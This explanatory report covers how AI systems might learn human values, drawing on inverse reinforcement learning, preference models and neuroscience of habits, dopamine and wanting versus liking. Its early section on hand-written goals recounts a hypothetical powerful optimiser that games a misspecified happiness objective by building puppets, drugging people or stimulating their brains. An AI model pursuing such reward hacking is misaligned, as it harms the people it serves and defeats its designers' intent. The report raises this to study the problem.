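# Learning human values when people do not fully know their own

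## What it means to learn someone's values

Value learning means building AI systems that infer from evidence what people care about and act on those inferences. It is part of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want, and it takes much of its mathematics from economics and the study of animal learning. Much of the difficulty comes from people and would remain even if the computers were perfect. Someone can want something for years, then get it and not enjoy it, or sincerely say they care about something they never act on.

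Suppose an accountant spends ten years working to become a partner at her firm. She turns down an easier job, works weekends and tells her friends that this is what she wants. When she gets the offer, she is elated for a week, but six months later she finds being a partner dull. She says she doesn't regret it.

In year five, an observer could easily conclude that she values being a partner, because her choices and her words agree. The week of the offer seems to confirm this. Six months later, several explanations fit. She may have wanted the partnership all along even though it was never going to give her much, or she may have misjudged how it would feel. She may have valued working toward it, or the standing, or the money for her parents' care. If it was the money, feeling flat is beside the point, since she gets the money anyway. Or her values may have changed around year eight. A powerful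 observer who wanted to help would have acted on the year-five conclusion and made her a partner then, and it isn't obvious that this would have been kind.

### Why learn values instead of writing them down

Programmers could state a system's goal themselves instead of having the system learn human values. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that this goes wrong even for goals that sound harmless. His main example is Bill Hibbard's 2001 proposal to train a simple system to recognise positive emotion from faces, voices and body language, then have a far more powerful system bring about as much of it as possible. The highest score would come from building enormous numbers of animatronic puppets that trigger the recogniser. If the programmers then insist on real humans, the system can score well by drugging people,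 and if they forbid drugs, it can directly stimulate the brain's pleasure centres. Each patch rules out one strategy, but the system still maximises the same count. Soares argues that the goal leaves out variables people care about, and that a strong optimiser will often push those variables to extremes. Hibbard later accepted the objection.

Soares thinks that a clever enough machine would understand what its makers meant, but that this understanding wouldn't make it share their purpose. People, for example, understand what sex evolved for and use contraception anyway.

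Nobody can write down a rule for spotting a cat in a video, but programmers can train a recogniser on examples. Proponents of value learning try to do the same with outcomes instead of images. According to *Mammalian Value Systems* (2016), a system that starts out unsure of human values and learns them by observing behaviour is much less likely to end up with a misspecified goal.

The case against hand-written goals seems strong, but the case for learned ones is weaker because examples can leave things out too. Soares points out that a training set that rates happy people high and suffering people low contains nothing about puppets, and the simplest generalisation from it may favour them again. He also asks, but leaves open, how a system could learn from operators who, like the accountant, have poor introspective access to their own goals.

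An online essay, *What is ambitious value learning?*, sets an even more demanding goal. It treats value learning as a way to define the behaviour people would want from an AI system, and it assumes infinite computing power and unlimited questions to a human. With the engineering obstacles removed, the remaining question is whether a person's values are definite enough to learn.

### Reward, policy and value function

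Most of the vocabulary for this topic comes from reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error using numerical scores. In reinforcement learning, a "value" is an estimate of future reward, while in discussions of alignment it is something like a moral principle. Lambert notes in *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of his textbook on training from human feedback, that papers often use both senses without separating them. Here, "values" means what a person cares about, and "value function" means the estimate of future reward.

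Reward is the signal that scores what has just happened. The reward function is the rule that sets the reward for each situation, and it is a tiny piece of code with a very large effect. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* illustrates this with AlphaZero, a program that learns board games. If it gets +1 for winning and −1 for losing, it becomes better and better at winning, but if the signs are swapped, it becomes better and better at losing. A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each situation, or the probability of each action. The value function is the total future reward expected from a situation under a given policy, with a discount factor that shrinks each reward a little for every step of delay.

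A toy version of the accountant's career has three states. Being a partner has a reward of 10 and ends the process, and the other two states have a reward of 0. The discount factor is 0.9.

| State | Reward there | Value function |
|---|---|---|
| Working towards partnership | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 |
| Holding the offer | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| Being a partner | 10 | 10 |

The years of work bring no immediate reward, but they have a value of 8.1 because they lead to reward later. An agent that chooses actions using the value function will therefore accept them.

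Now treat those numbers as the agent's expectations, and suppose that the partnership, when it comes, pays 2. The reward prediction error is the reward received or newly expected, minus the reward expected before: 2 − 10 = −8. A learning agent moves its estimate by some fraction of the error. With a fraction of one half, the estimate for being a partner falls from 10 to 6. For a simple chain like this one, the update rule that Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out for the general case comes down to:

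new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + γ × estimate for the next state − old estimate)

Here α is the fraction, or learning rate, and γ is the discount factor. After this one update, the estimates for the two earlier states are still 8.1 and 9. They can change only when the agent passes through those states again, so a learner this simple would start seeking a second partnership with those high estimates unchanged.

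Prediction errors persist after learning is complete. A course at Princeton University (2025) gives the example of a cue that is followed by a reward half the time. The learned expectation settles at 0.5. After that, each reward of 1 produces an error of +0.5 and each omission produces an error of −0.5. These errors cancel on average, so the estimate stays roughly the same.

None of this establishes what the 2 stands for in a person. It could be pleasure, satisfaction with her standing, or some quantity in the brain that she cannot feel.

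### Working backwards from behaviour

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a good policy. Inverse reinforcement learning, as Ng and Russell (2000) posed it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, extracts a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They wanted to use it to explain how people and animals learn, and to give machines a reward function for tasks where nobody can write a good one. Rawat and Rust give scrambling an egg as an example of such a task.

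A machine that learns a person's reward function can work out what to do in situations the person never met, where a copy of the person's behaviour is of little use. The largest published application of this approach that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Engineers fitted a model with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips to learn how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24%.

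One widely used version is maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. In rough outline, the analyst describes each route by features, such as minutes taken and metres climbed, and gives each feature a weight. The algorithm computes how a near-optimal traveller with those weights would behave, adds up the features of the simulated routes, and compares the totals with those of the real travellers. If the real travellers climb less, the algorithm makes the weight on climbing more negative, and it repeats the cycle until the totals match. An early application to taxi drivers in Pittsburgh predicted nearly 80% of the routes set aside for testing. Good prediction does not show that the weights are the drivers' own, since many reward functions produce the same behaviour.

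*The Concept of Criticality in AI Safety* (2022) describes two further weaknesses of the original version. First, the machine adopts the person's reward function as its own, so a robot watching someone enjoy coffee might learn to want coffee instead of learning to make it for them. Second, the method assumes that the person acts optimally, which rules out much of teaching, because someone who slows down to demonstrate a task is not doing it the best way. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning addresses both weaknesses by treating the person as a teacher and the learning as a joint effort to maximise the person's reward.

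### The logistic choice model

Since people don't act optimally, a value learner needs a human model, meaning an assumption about how a person's values produce their choices and statements, errors included. The standard one is the logistic choice rule, which AI researchers call Boltzmann rationality. For a choice between A and B it reads:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × [U(A) − U(B)]))

U is the total reward the chooser expects from an option. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes β as a "rationality parameter". When β is zero, the person chooses at random, and as β grows towards infinity, the chance of choosing the better option approaches 100%. When β is 1, a person choosing between two options takes the better one 73% of the time if its expected reward is one unit higher, and 88% of the time if it is two units higher.

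The formula assumes that a person has one fixed reward function, knows it, and follows it except for random slips, which are rarer the more reward they lose. Economists reach the same formula from different assumptions. In the models that Rawat and Rust survey, the chooser also knows her reward function but makes no slips, and her choices look random only because outsiders can't see everything that affects her reward.

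That assumption strongly affects what the model infers. Suppose the accountant decides each year whether to stay on the partnership track, with β at 1, and compare two hypotheses: staying is better for her by one unit, or worse by one unit. Each year she stays multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by about 2.7, so ten years multiply them by about 22,000. This calculation treats her ten decisions as ten independent chances to make a mistake. If she formed a mistaken idea of partnership in the first year and kept it, the ten decisions are closer to a single piece of evidence that the model has counted ten times. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue more generally that people depart from optimal choice in systematic ways, which random noise cannot represent.

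### What a learner can observe

A value learner has choices, statements, and bodily or neural measurements to go on.

Inverse reinforcement learning was designed to infer people's values from their choices. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) points out that choices are incomplete evidence, because people care about many outcomes they never get to act on. The paper proposes inferring some of a person's values from their other values, for instance inferring the value they place on a thing from the ends it serves.

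Statements range from "this is what I want" to a judgment that one answer is better than another. The standard formula for such comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which is the logistic rule again. Each item has a hidden score, and the probability that a judge prefers one item depends on the difference between the two scores. In *Lecture 2* of his course, Lambert shows how to use this for training. A neural network, the reward model, scores two replies to the same prompt, and training adjusts it until the reply that the judge chose tends to score higher. Only differences matter, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing, and the scores can rank two replies without settling whether either is good. Lambert calls the Bradley–Terry model a useful approximation, "not a law of nature". Researchers have also applied the logistic rule to written-out reward functions and ordinary sentences,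 in effect treating a statement as a choice of what to say.

Neural measurements seem to avoid both. When a person perceives an error, an electrode cap (EEG) can detect a characteristic response called the error-related potential. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) uses this response in place of a reward, because it is involuntary and nobody has to stop and press a button. It also notes that many earlier systems needed calibration for each user. *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025) and *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (2026) use fNIRS, which tracks blood flow in the brain with near-infrared light, partly because EEG signals are brief and easily contaminated.

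The error response shows that a move by a robot or a game character looked wrong to somebody, which is much narrower than showing what that person really values, beyond what they say. A cap worn by the accountant in year five might have detected her dismay at every lost client, but it would not have helped determine whether the partnership was worth having.

### Human feedback in today's language models

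Developers of deployed language models rely heavily on comparisons. Lambert describes a sequence in which a model trained to predict text first learns to follow instructions from example replies. Human or AI annotators then compare pairs of replies, and the reward model learns from their choices. Finally, reinforcement learning pushes the language model towards replies that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. The method is useful when there is no correct answer to check against, as in Lambert's example of comparing two short poems about an optimistic goldfish.

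Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, lists preference data used during reinforcement learning. It also lists chats and coding sessions from users who press a feedback button or otherwise allow their data to be used, data from employees' use of internal versions, and synthetic data from other AI models. The summary gives no proportions, so an outsider cannot tell from it how much human judgement shaped the model's behaviour.

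This is value learning only in a limited sense. Lambert observes that developers mostly use it to improve performance on specific skills, and they seldom measure how well the result fits particular values. The reward model combines many kinds of judgement into a single number, and annotators' preferences can shift as they work through a long batch. When an annotator picks the clearer answer, the choice is decent evidence about clarity but very little evidence about what that person wants from the next ten years.

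### Three questions

In the logistic model, one reward function produces the accountant's choices, she knows that function, and a helpful machine is supposed to maximise it. Her case suggests that a single function may not fit all three roles.

What drove her for ten years is a question for psychology and neuroscience, which study the processes that make a goal attractive and keep it so. How much she knew about what drove her is a separate question, and her sincerity doesn't settle it, since in year five she could have been sincere but mistaken. A third question is whether someone trying to help her should give weight to the pull she felt, the flatness afterwards, her present claim to have no regrets, or something else. More data about her will not answer that by itself. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, doubt that human preferences are the right target for AI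 systems, because sociopaths and sadists have preferences too.

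## How the brain learns to value things

The toy agent of the previous section used one value function for every choice. Research on animals and people suggests that their choices are less unified. Neuroscientists often describe three systems that influence what an animal does: a model-based system that plans, a model-free system that stores the results of past actions, and a Pavlovian system of inborn responses. Most of the time they favour the same action, because food that was good yesterday is usually good today. They favour different actions when something changes, so experimenters alter one thing and observe whether the behaviour changes too.

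### Three ways to value an action

Model-based control relies on a world model, a mental map of which situations follow which actions and how good each situation is. The animal values an action by simulating the series of situations that would follow and adding up the rewards. Drummond and Niv, in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, give the example of someone who learns that her route home is blocked and can plan a new one without first driving up to the barrier. This kind of planning can take a lot of computation, since three options at every step produce 59,049 possible ten-step plans.

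Model-free control doesn't use the map. It keeps a single number for each action in each situation and adjusts it by the reward prediction error, using the update rule from the previous section. This makes choosing easy, because the animal takes the action with the highest number. However, the number is a total of everything that used to follow the action, with no record of what went into it. The driver's stored value for turning left doesn't show how much of it depended on the blocked road, so hearing about the roadblock doesn't change it. The value falls only after she has turned left and lost half an hour.

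Model-free learning also uses different errors from model-based learning, as Gläscher, Daw and colleagues explain in *States versus Rewards* (2010). Model-free learning uses errors in predicting reward, while model-based learning uses errors in predicting the next state to learn which state follows which.

Pavlovian control involves much less learning. *Values and actions in aversion* (Dayan and Seymour, 2009) describes Pavlovian responses as powerful but inflexible, and specified in advance by evolution. Animals approach food and withdraw from threats, whether or not this helps them. In an experiment that Hershberger published in 1986, animals approached food even though this made it move away and backing off would have brought it closer.

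### One lever, three predictions

Suppose a hungry rat learns to press a lever. A pellet drops into a tray one step later, and the rat eats it. The pellet has a reward of 10, the discount factor is 0.9, and doing nothing is worth 0. An experimenter then takes the rat away from the lever, lets it eat some pellets, and makes it ill, so that a pellet is now worth −2. The rat goes back to the lever.

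| System | What it stores | Value of pressing before the illness | Value of pressing after it | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based | Pressing brings a pellet; what a pellet is worth now | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0.9 × (−2) = −1.8 | The rat stops pressing |
| Model-free | One number for pressing | 9 | 9 | The rat keeps pressing |
| Pavlovian | Inborn responses to food and signs of food | None for the press itself | None for the press itself | The rat approaches or avoids the tray, depending on how it now reacts to signs of food |

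The test has to take place without pellets, because if the rat tasted them, the model-free value would soon fall too. The value still falls during the test, since each press without a pellet produces a negative prediction error. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first press lowers it from 9 to 8.1, and ten presses lower it to about 3.1. The same happens in a rat whose pellets never made it ill, so the test measures the difference between the two rats.

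The Pavlovian prediction is the least clear. A sound that used to accompany a food can make an animal or a person more likely to perform the action that earned that food, so Pavlovian learning can affect lever pressing indirectly. Eder and Dignath (2019), in *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, reviewed experiments on such cues and found that they kept their influence after a weak devaluation, such as letting someone eat their fill of the food, but that a strong and complete devaluation disrupted it substantially. The sound might therefore still make a rat that is merely full press the lever more, but it would probably lose most of its effect on a rat that associates the pellets with sickness.

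### What the rats did

This procedure is called outcome devaluation, and the answer depended on how much training the rats had. Drummond and Niv describe a version in which some rats had about four daily sessions at the lever and others had fifteen. After the rats had eaten the food, the experimenters injected them with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. In the test without food, the moderately trained rats pressed much less than before, but the extensively trained rats kept pressing even though they no longer wanted the food.

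Researchers call behaviour goal-directed if it changes when the outcome does, and habitual if it doesn't. Evidence for both kinds of behaviour partly supported both sides of an old dispute. Edward Thorndike thought that reward strengthens a link between a situation and a response, without the animal learning anything about the outcome. Edward Tolman thought that animals learn what their actions lead to.

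A single system that becomes less sensitive to outcomes with practice could also produce this pattern, but lesion studies make that explanation less likely. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, part of a large structure deep in the brain, stopped pressing for the spoiled food even after extensive training. But rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex, at the front of the brain, kept pressing after only moderate training. Each circuit seems able to control the behaviour when the other is damaged.

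A rat can also switch between the two modes within a few seconds. Balleine and colleagues trained hungry rats to press a lever and then pull a chain to get food, and tested them when they were full. The rats kept pressing the lever but were much less likely to then pull the chain. Whether an observer thought the rats wanted the food would depend on which of the two actions they watched.

One explanation is that the brain relies on whichever system's estimate is more certain. Model-free estimates become more certain with practice, while errors in a simulation add up with every extra step. The chain is one step from the food, so planning is reliable there. The lever is more steps away, so the brain relies on the stored value instead. The same idea may explain why rats stay goal-directed for longer when they choose between two levers for different flavours of pellet, since each lever gets only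 about half the practice.

These findings may not all apply directly to people. Most people have turned towards their old address while driving and talking to a passenger, but *Bad habits–good goals?* (2024), a meta-analysis on alcoholism, notes that researchers have found it difficult to induce habits in human laboratory tasks. It places responses on a continuum between habitual and goal-directed, rather than sorting them into two categories.

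### The two-step task

Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, measured both kinds of control in people without training a habit first. Seventeen adults played 201 rounds of a game inside a brain scanner. In each round they chose between two Tibetan characters, which led to one of two coloured screens. One character led to the first screen 70% of the time and the second screen 30% of the time, and the other character had the reverse odds. Each screen offered two further options that might pay money. The chances of a payout drifted slowly between 25% and 75%, so the players had to keep learning.

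Rounds with an unusual transition are the informative ones. Suppose a player picks character A, which usually leads to pink, but she lands on blue and wins. Under model-free control, she should pick A again because it led to a win. Under model-based control, the win raises her estimate for blue, which favors B because B usually leads to blue. If that estimate rises by 10 points, the value of B rises by 7 and the value of A by only 3.

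The players' choices showed both patterns. They tended to repeat a choice that had paid off, but they also took into account whether the transition had been common or rare. The estimated effect of reward was positive for 14 of the 17 players, the estimated effect that indicates planning was positive for 10, and both were positive for 7. Daw and colleagues fitted a model that mixes the values from the two methods, and the median mixture was 61% model-free and 39% model-based.

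Those percentages vary with the task, the circumstances and the person. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* (2022) points out that the original game gave players little incentive to plan, and that a later version rewarded planning more. According to Drummond and Niv, people plan less when they are stressed or doing a second task at the same time, and young children rely mostly on model-free learning. Still, a mixture of the two methods keeps turning up. In *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions* (2025), the weight between them averaged 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.22, so people differed a lot.

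The scanner results were more surprising. Activity in the ventral striatum reflected a mixture of model-free and model-based predictions, and the model-based part was larger in players who planned more. Under the standard theory, this region carries model-free prediction errors, so its activity should have ignored the structure of the game even in players whose choices took it into account. Daw and colleagues concluded that the result challenges the idea of a separate model-free learner. However, this type of brain scan measures blood oxygen, so the model-based signal may not have come from dopamine, the chemical that the theory is about.

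### Muehlhauser's conjecture

If several systems contribute to every choice, perhaps only one of them contains what people really value. Muehlhauser (2012), in *The Human’s Hidden Utility Function (Maybe)*, put this forward as a possible shortcut for AI alignment. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are conditions of consistency for choices between gambles. Anyone who satisfies them chooses as if to maximise the expected value of a single utility function. The argument runs roughly as follows:

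1. People violate the axioms, so no single utility function fits their choices.
2. They do so because three systems value the same options differently and all three influence the choice.
3. The model-based system, taken alone, uses something like a utility function.
4. On reflection, people would reject what the model-free and Pavlovian systems contribute, as crude substitutes for planning.
5. **So:** people have a hidden utility function, which would show itself if the model-based system alone decided.

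Muehlhauser hoped this might help with coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI system should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought better. He was tentative, and said nobody yet knew whether the model-based system uses a coherent utility function.

The claim that people violate the axioms is fine as long as "utility function" means something stable about outcomes. Otherwise it is empty, since one can always invent a function that gives 1 to whatever a person did and 0 to everything else. It's less clear that competing systems cause the violations. One reader replied to Muehlhauser that people would violate any set of axioms because people aren't formally flawless. A planner with limited time also makes mistakes. In Drummond and Niv's example, a chess player who stops considering a line as soon as it looks bad will miss a queen sacrifice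 that leads to checkmate.

A deeper problem is that no chess player searches from the opening to the end of the game. Players look a few moves ahead and then judge the position by experience, which amounts to planning with stored model-free values at the end of each branch. Without those values, the planner couldn't evaluate anything more than a few moves away. It's therefore hard to say what "the model-based system alone" would choose in a decision like the accountant's, whose payoff was years off.

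Information may also flow the other way. Daw and colleagues suggest that predictions from planning could help train the model-free system, which would then carry out a planner's recommendations without planning again. In that case, some habits would be stored plans. Drummond and Niv reply that such cooperation is compatible with two separate algorithms, and the lesion results do support there being two. But separate algorithms aren't nearly enough for Muehlhauser, who needs a planner whose values don't depend on the systems he wants to discard.

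### Habits that store no values

The conjecture also assumes that all three systems compute values. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig dispute this for habits in *Habits without Values* (2019). In their model, taking an action in a situation strengthens the tendency to take it there again, whether or not it led to reward. A habit therefore contains no estimate of future reward, not even an outdated one.

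The model's simulated habits persist after the outcome is devalued and after the action stops causing the reward. The model also explains why people in repeated-choice tasks tend to stick with their last choice for no evident reason. The players in the two-step task also clearly tended to repeat their first choice, apart from any effect of reward.

Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, varied how often participants made a response independently of its value. The more often participants chose a response in training, the stronger their habit was in the test. These habits had little relation to measures based on the idea that habit is a kind of stored value, which suggests that researchers have been using "habit" to mean two different things.

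*Hierarchical Action Control* (2019) raises an objection based on sequences of actions. In one experiment, rats learned two sequences, each leading to a different outcome. The individual movements looked habitual because devaluing an outcome didn't affect them, but the rats performed the sequence that led to the devalued outcome less often. On this view, an apparent habit can be part of a larger routine that still serves a goal, and an experimenter who counts only single lever presses will miss that goal.

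Some reinforcement learning methods, known as policy-gradient methods, adjust the policy directly and can act without looking up the value of any action. Fox and Loewenstein (2025) point out in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?* that these methods still need values to learn. Miller's proposal is more radical because it removes values from habit learning too, since repetition alone is enough to strengthen a habit. But then something else has to explain why animals so often repeat useful actions.

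### What dopamine signals

Recent work on dopamine suggests an answer. In the standard account, summarised in *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* (2026), midbrain dopamine neurons become more active when a reward is better than expected, do not change when it is fully expected, and become less active when an expected reward does not arrive. This is the reward prediction error described in the previous section. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) calls the idea one of the most influential in neuroscience, "although not without controversy".

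Until recently nobody could measure fast dopamine signals in healthy people. In *Dynamics of dopamine transients in human olfactory epithelium during reward learning*, Sands, Batten and colleagues (2026) measured them in the nose, where the tissue that detects smells also releases dopamine. Volunteers learned to predict sips of liquid in one task and money in another. As they learned, the peak of the signal moved from the reward to the cue that predicted it, as it should under the theory. The work is a preprint, and the signal came from the nose rather than the striatum, but the match is encouraging for the standard account.

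Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, found a different kind of dopamine signal in mice. The mice heard a burst of tones and went to a left or right port depending on whether the tones were mostly high or mostly low. Dopamine in the ventral striatum behaved like a reward prediction error. In the tail of the striatum, further back, dopamine rose when the mouse moved towards the side opposite the recorded half of the brain, and it did not change significantly when rewards were larger or smaller than expected.

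Greenstreet and colleagues interpret the signal in the tail as an action prediction error, the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly the situation predicted it. If a sound predicts a left turn with a strength of 0.6 and the mouse turns left, the error is 0.4. After more practice the strength might be 0.95 and the error only 0.05. The signal did shrink as the mice learned, and it grew again when an unfamiliar noise replaced the usual sound.

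They then tested whether the signal affects behavior. When they triggered dopamine release in the tail of the striatum as a mouse made its choice, the mouse gradually became more likely to make that choice in response to the same sound. Triggering the release when the outcome arrived had no such effect. The mice neither sought out nor avoided a place where they received the stimulation, so there was no sign that they found it pleasant or unpleasant.

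In a computer model, a learner with only action prediction errors never mastered the task, because it began by choosing at random and kept repeating those random choices. When combined with a reward-based learner, it sped up learning and gradually took over. The results in mice were similar. Switching off neurons in the tail of the striatum had little effect early in training, but had a consistent effect once the mice were choosing correctly more than about 65% of the time. So reward can establish an action that repetition then maintains. That would explain why value-free habits are often sensible but can persist after they stop being useful.

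Greenstreet and colleagues note that the same region also responds to threats, and how the two signals fit together is unclear. Their main evidence comes from a single task in mice. There is also good evidence that dopamine can create real values elsewhere. In *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations*, Pan-Vazquez, Zimmerman and colleagues (2025) let mice choose between actions rewarded only with stimulation of dopamine neurons, together with a sound. This was enough to produce activity in the striatum that tracked the value of each action.

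Dopamine can also respond to prediction errors about things that have no value. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) recorded dopamine while rats learned that one neutral cue followed another, and found that it tracked errors in those predictions. A world model needs this kind of learning. Dopamine signals also differ by brain region. In *Region-specific weighting of sensory intensity and reward prediction error by dopamine signals*, Bouchard, Boutin and colleagues (2026) report that dopamine mostly reflected reward prediction error in the striatum, but mostly reflected stimulus intensity in the prefrontal cortex and part of the amygdala.

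Signaling reward prediction errors is still one important function of dopamine. But a burst of dopamine alone might mean that something was better than expected, a neutral event was surprising, a movement was unusual, or a stimulus was strong. Dopamine also plays a role in wanting things, which is separate from learning. Even with a perfect dopamine sensor, a value learner would need to know where the signal came from and what else was happening before it could infer anything about a person's values.

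### Where a planner's goals come from

Even a perfect planner needs a way to value outcomes. The model-based rat stopped pressing because a pellet had become worth −2, a value that planning didn't produce. A rat has no engineer to write its reward function, as an artificial agent does. In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield (2019) treat the origin of an animal's values as an open challenge for reinforcement learning as a theory of animal behaviour. They also ask how the theory can account for changes in value with context.

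In some theories, an animal tracks its current and desired internal states and tries to reduce the distance between them. Suppose a rat's desired energy level is 10 and a food pellet adds 3. If the rat's level is 4, the pellet raises it to 7 and reduces the distance from 6 to 3, so the pellet's value is 3. If the level is 9, the pellet raises it to 12 and increases the distance from 1 to 2, so its value is −1. An animal with several such needs must also weigh them against each other.

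This makes it doubtful that the utility function belongs to the model-based system, though one could still define such a function over pellets and hunger together. One reader of Muehlhauser's post asked where that system's ultimate goals come from, and another suggested that inborn, Pavlovian processes supply them. If that's right, discarding the Pavlovian system would remove the source of the function Muehlhauser hoped to uncover. The question is still open. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, de Font-Reaulx (2026) asks what in a person, if anything, corresponds to a reward function.

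### Values in how a person divides up a situation

The philosopher Sara Aronowitz argued in 2024 that even a complete reward function would leave out some of what people value. Her main example is Masha, who grew up keeping Jewish religious law and is now a convinced atheist. When Masha plans a meal, she still asks whether to have meat or dairy. She might have eaten something else if she had asked instead whether to have spicy food. Aronowitz thinks that Masha's old values survive in her state space, the set of situations and options she considers when planning.

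Aronowitz argues that a person's state space reflects more than their goals, because people's ways of dividing up the world also come from upbringing, language and culture, and don't update whenever their goals change. In one study, French speakers watching videos were more likely than German speakers to mark a new event when someone changed direction, which matches how the two languages describe motion. By contrast, when a designer picks a robot's map to suit its job, the goal explains the map. A robot that trims a hedge maze needs the height of the hedges, while a robot that walks through the maze can manage with a floor plan.

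From this Aronowitz concludes that state spaces are part of valuing. On her view, Masha is ambivalent rather than a committed atheist with an outdated mental map, and could resolve the ambivalence by changing either side. The evidence for this is fairly thin. Aronowitz knows of no experiment on whether people's former values persist in this way, and marking a change of direction has little to do with values. Someone could also accept Aronowitz's whole account of how Masha plans and still call the question about meat a leftover habit of thought.

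Even a weaker version of her point raises a problem for the conjecture. She describes Hamza, who cares about birds but compares windows only by whether they have one pane or two. He knows that a visible coating protects birds better, but he doesn't think of it when choosing, so he buys the wrong windows. An observer who assumed that Hamza had compared the coatings would infer that he doesn't care much about birds. Letting his model-based system decide alone wouldn't help, because it was already planning, but with the wrong categories.

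### Would people reject the other systems?

Muehlhauser's remaining premise is that people would, on reflection, side with the planner. Sometimes they clearly would, as when someone drives to an old address out of habit. But Drummond and Niv insist that neither system is irrational. In a stable world, with enough experience, stored values lead to the best available choices and avoid the errors that build up in a long simulation.

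According to Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky worried instead that someone might discover that love and friendship were in the other two systems. One commenter said that the calculating part of his mind seemed to have no objection to killing a million people to save a million and ten, and that what stopped him felt more like avoiding something unpleasant. This is weak evidence, as he acknowledged, because it comes from introspection. Still, which reactions a person endorses is a separate question from which circuit produces them, and nobody has shown that people would give up such a reaction once they learned that it didn't come from planning.

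### One act, several possible sources

Suppose the accountant opens her laptop on a Sunday in year eight. She may have worked out that the partnership will pay for her parents' care. Or Sunday work may have earned her praise in her first years at the firm, and the stored value remains although the praise has stopped. A message from a senior partner may have set off an inborn response to a threat. Or she may be acting out of habit, having worked every Sunday for years. All four causes look the same from the outside, but a plan is evidence of what she expects now, a stored value is evidence of what used to be rewarding, and a value-free habit is mainly evidence of what she has done before.

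An observer could try a version of the devaluation test. If her parents' care became free, she should cut back on Sundays, provided she was planning and her reason was to pay for that care. If she carried on, she might be acting out of habit, or the money might never have been her reason. The test works well with rats because the experimenter knows which outcome the lever produced. With a person, the observer has to guess which outcome she was working for as well as whether she was planning or acting out of habit.

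Repetition can make it harder to infer what someone wants from what they do. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (2016) describes an experiment in which participants watched an agent take the shortest path home from work either two or eight times before a new shortcut opened. If the agent keeps to the old path, an observer who assumes it is planning will infer that it prefers that path, perhaps for the scenery. Under the logistic choice model, every further trip along the old path strengthens that inference. But practice also turns choices into habits, so eight trips may reveal less than two about what the agent wants now.

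## Wanting something and liking it

People can pursue things with energy and ingenuity and then get little pleasure from them. Habit can keep someone doing a thing long after the reason for it has gone, but it doesn't easily explain this kind of pursuit. Since the late 1980s Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, psychologists at the University of Michigan, have argued that the brain has partly separate systems for pursuing a reward and for enjoying it. Wanting, in their sense, is the motivational pull of a reward or of a cue for it, and liking is the pleasure the reward gives when someone has it.

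The technical name for this pull is incentive salience. It makes a cue hard to ignore and draws an animal towards it, even if the animal expects no pleasure or doesn't notice the pull. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) puts this "wanting" in quotation marks to distinguish it from ordinary wanting, in which a person thinks that something would be good to have. The two usually occur together, but a smoker can sincerely decide to quit and still be unable to stop looking at the packet on the table. In this report, "wanting" means the pull, and "considered desire" means what the person thinks is worth having.

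### Measuring a pull and a pleasure

Experimenters measure wanting by effort and approach, such as how often a rat presses a lever, how quickly it goes to the food dish, or whether it will climb a barrier. In a stricter test, the experimenter plays a sound that used to come before sugar, while pressing the lever produces nothing, and counts the extra presses. The rat has no sugar to taste, so fresh enjoyment can't be causing them.

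Liking is harder to measure in an animal that can't describe it. Human babies lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, and apes, monkeys and rats make similar faces. The taste reactivity test counts these reactions. In *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*, Murata and Berridge (2026) delivered a millilitre of weak sugar solution into rats' mouths through a tube over one minute, and scored the video frame by frame. They counted tongue protrusions and paw licks as liking, and gapes, head shakes and chin rubs as disgust. The rat doesn't have to do anything to get the sugar, so its score doesn't depend on how hard it would work for sugar.

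With this test, researchers have found small areas of the brain, called hedonic hotspots, where certain drugs increase rats' liking reactions to sweetness. Murata and Berridge list five known hotspots and report another in the olfactory tubercle, a region that receives signals about smell. Each of three drugs increased liking reactions when injected there in 13 rats. None of the drugs did so in 12 rats injected in a neighbouring part of the tubercle, and one of them, an opioid, slightly reduced the reactions. The drugs produced no licking before the sugar arrived, so they seem to have changed the response to the taste rather than simply triggering tongue movements. Another known hotspot is in the ventral pallidum, an area that passes on signals about reward. According to *Deep Brain Stimulation for Obesity*, killing or silencing the cells there makes animals react to sugar with disgust.

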